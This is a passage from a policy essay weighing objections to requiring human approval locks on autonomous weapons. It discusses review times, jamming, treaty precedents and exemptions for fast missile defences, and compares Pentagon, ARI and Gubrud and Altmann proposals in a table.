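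For planned attacks on fixed targets, this fear is mostly unfounded. If an air force wants to strike 1,000 buildings and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each, the reviews would take 5.6 hours. Twenty seconds is too short for a good review of a decision to destroy a building, but even ten minutes each would take only 167 hours, which 21 people could cover in one eight-hour shift. The mandate would take staff time but would hardly delay the campaign. The objection is much stronger for a moving truck, which can disappear during the 22 seconds that three simultaneous approvals took in the earlier example. It is strongest near the front, where the approvals may not reach the drone.

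A second objection is that a mandate would put armies that obey it at a disadvantage. If one army locks its drones and its enemy does not, jamming will stop more of the first army's attacks. Gubrud and Altmann reply that countries generally respect several weapons bans that have no inspections, including those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. These are weak precedents, because armies lose little by giving up such weapons, whereas a drone that keeps working under jamming can be very valuable.

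Gubrud and Altmann also expected that a country would struggle to hide the large-scale testing that powerful autonomous weapons need. That may still be true of a robotic warship, but the Ukrainian "Terminator mode" test is evidence against it for small drones. By Kokhanovskyy's account, the test stayed out of public view for about two years.

However, a lock protects an army from its own faulty software whatever the enemy does, so a government could sensibly require locks on some of its weapons without waiting for a treaty.

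The third objection concerns defences against missiles. Suppose a ship detects a missile 12 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, and its gun must open fire when the missile is 3 kilometres away. The crew has 30 seconds, just enough for three simultaneous approvals. If the missile flies at 900 metres a second, the crew has ten seconds, and three approvals would come too late. Approval would also come too late if ten of the slower missiles arrived at once, because the reviewer would need 200 seconds.

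All the existing rules and proposals make some allowance for such weapons.

| Rule or proposal | Human decision it requires | Treatment of fast defences |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Three senior officials approve each type of autonomous weapon, twice | No senior review if operators supervise the weapon and it defends against attacks by targeting objects, not people |
| ARI | At least five seconds for a decision before each autonomous lethal attack | Exempt if any delay would be unworkable |
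| Gubrud and Altmann | An accountable commander and operator, who may be the same person, for each attack | Exempt if people supervise the weapon and human reactions are too slow, but never against human targets |

Gubrud and Altmann's version of the exemption is the most careful, because the weapon would have to leave the decision to a person until safety required an automatic response. Against the slower missile, the crew would have their full 30 seconds to decide, and the gun would fire by itself only if they had not decided by then.

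A loosely worded exemption could leave the mandate with little effect. The Pentagon's exemption covers supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, as well as places with people in them. It applies only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, but that includes trucks, which usually have drivers. If a mandate used the same wording, an army could leave the lock off when attacking a truck near one of its drones by describing the attack as defence.

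A mandate for these locks would be easiest to defend for planned attacks on fixed targets in populated areas, because people have time to examine a target that will not move and a mistake could kill many civilians. The gas station in Zaporizhzhia was such a target, but a mandate would have protected the people there only if Russia had accepted and obeyed it.
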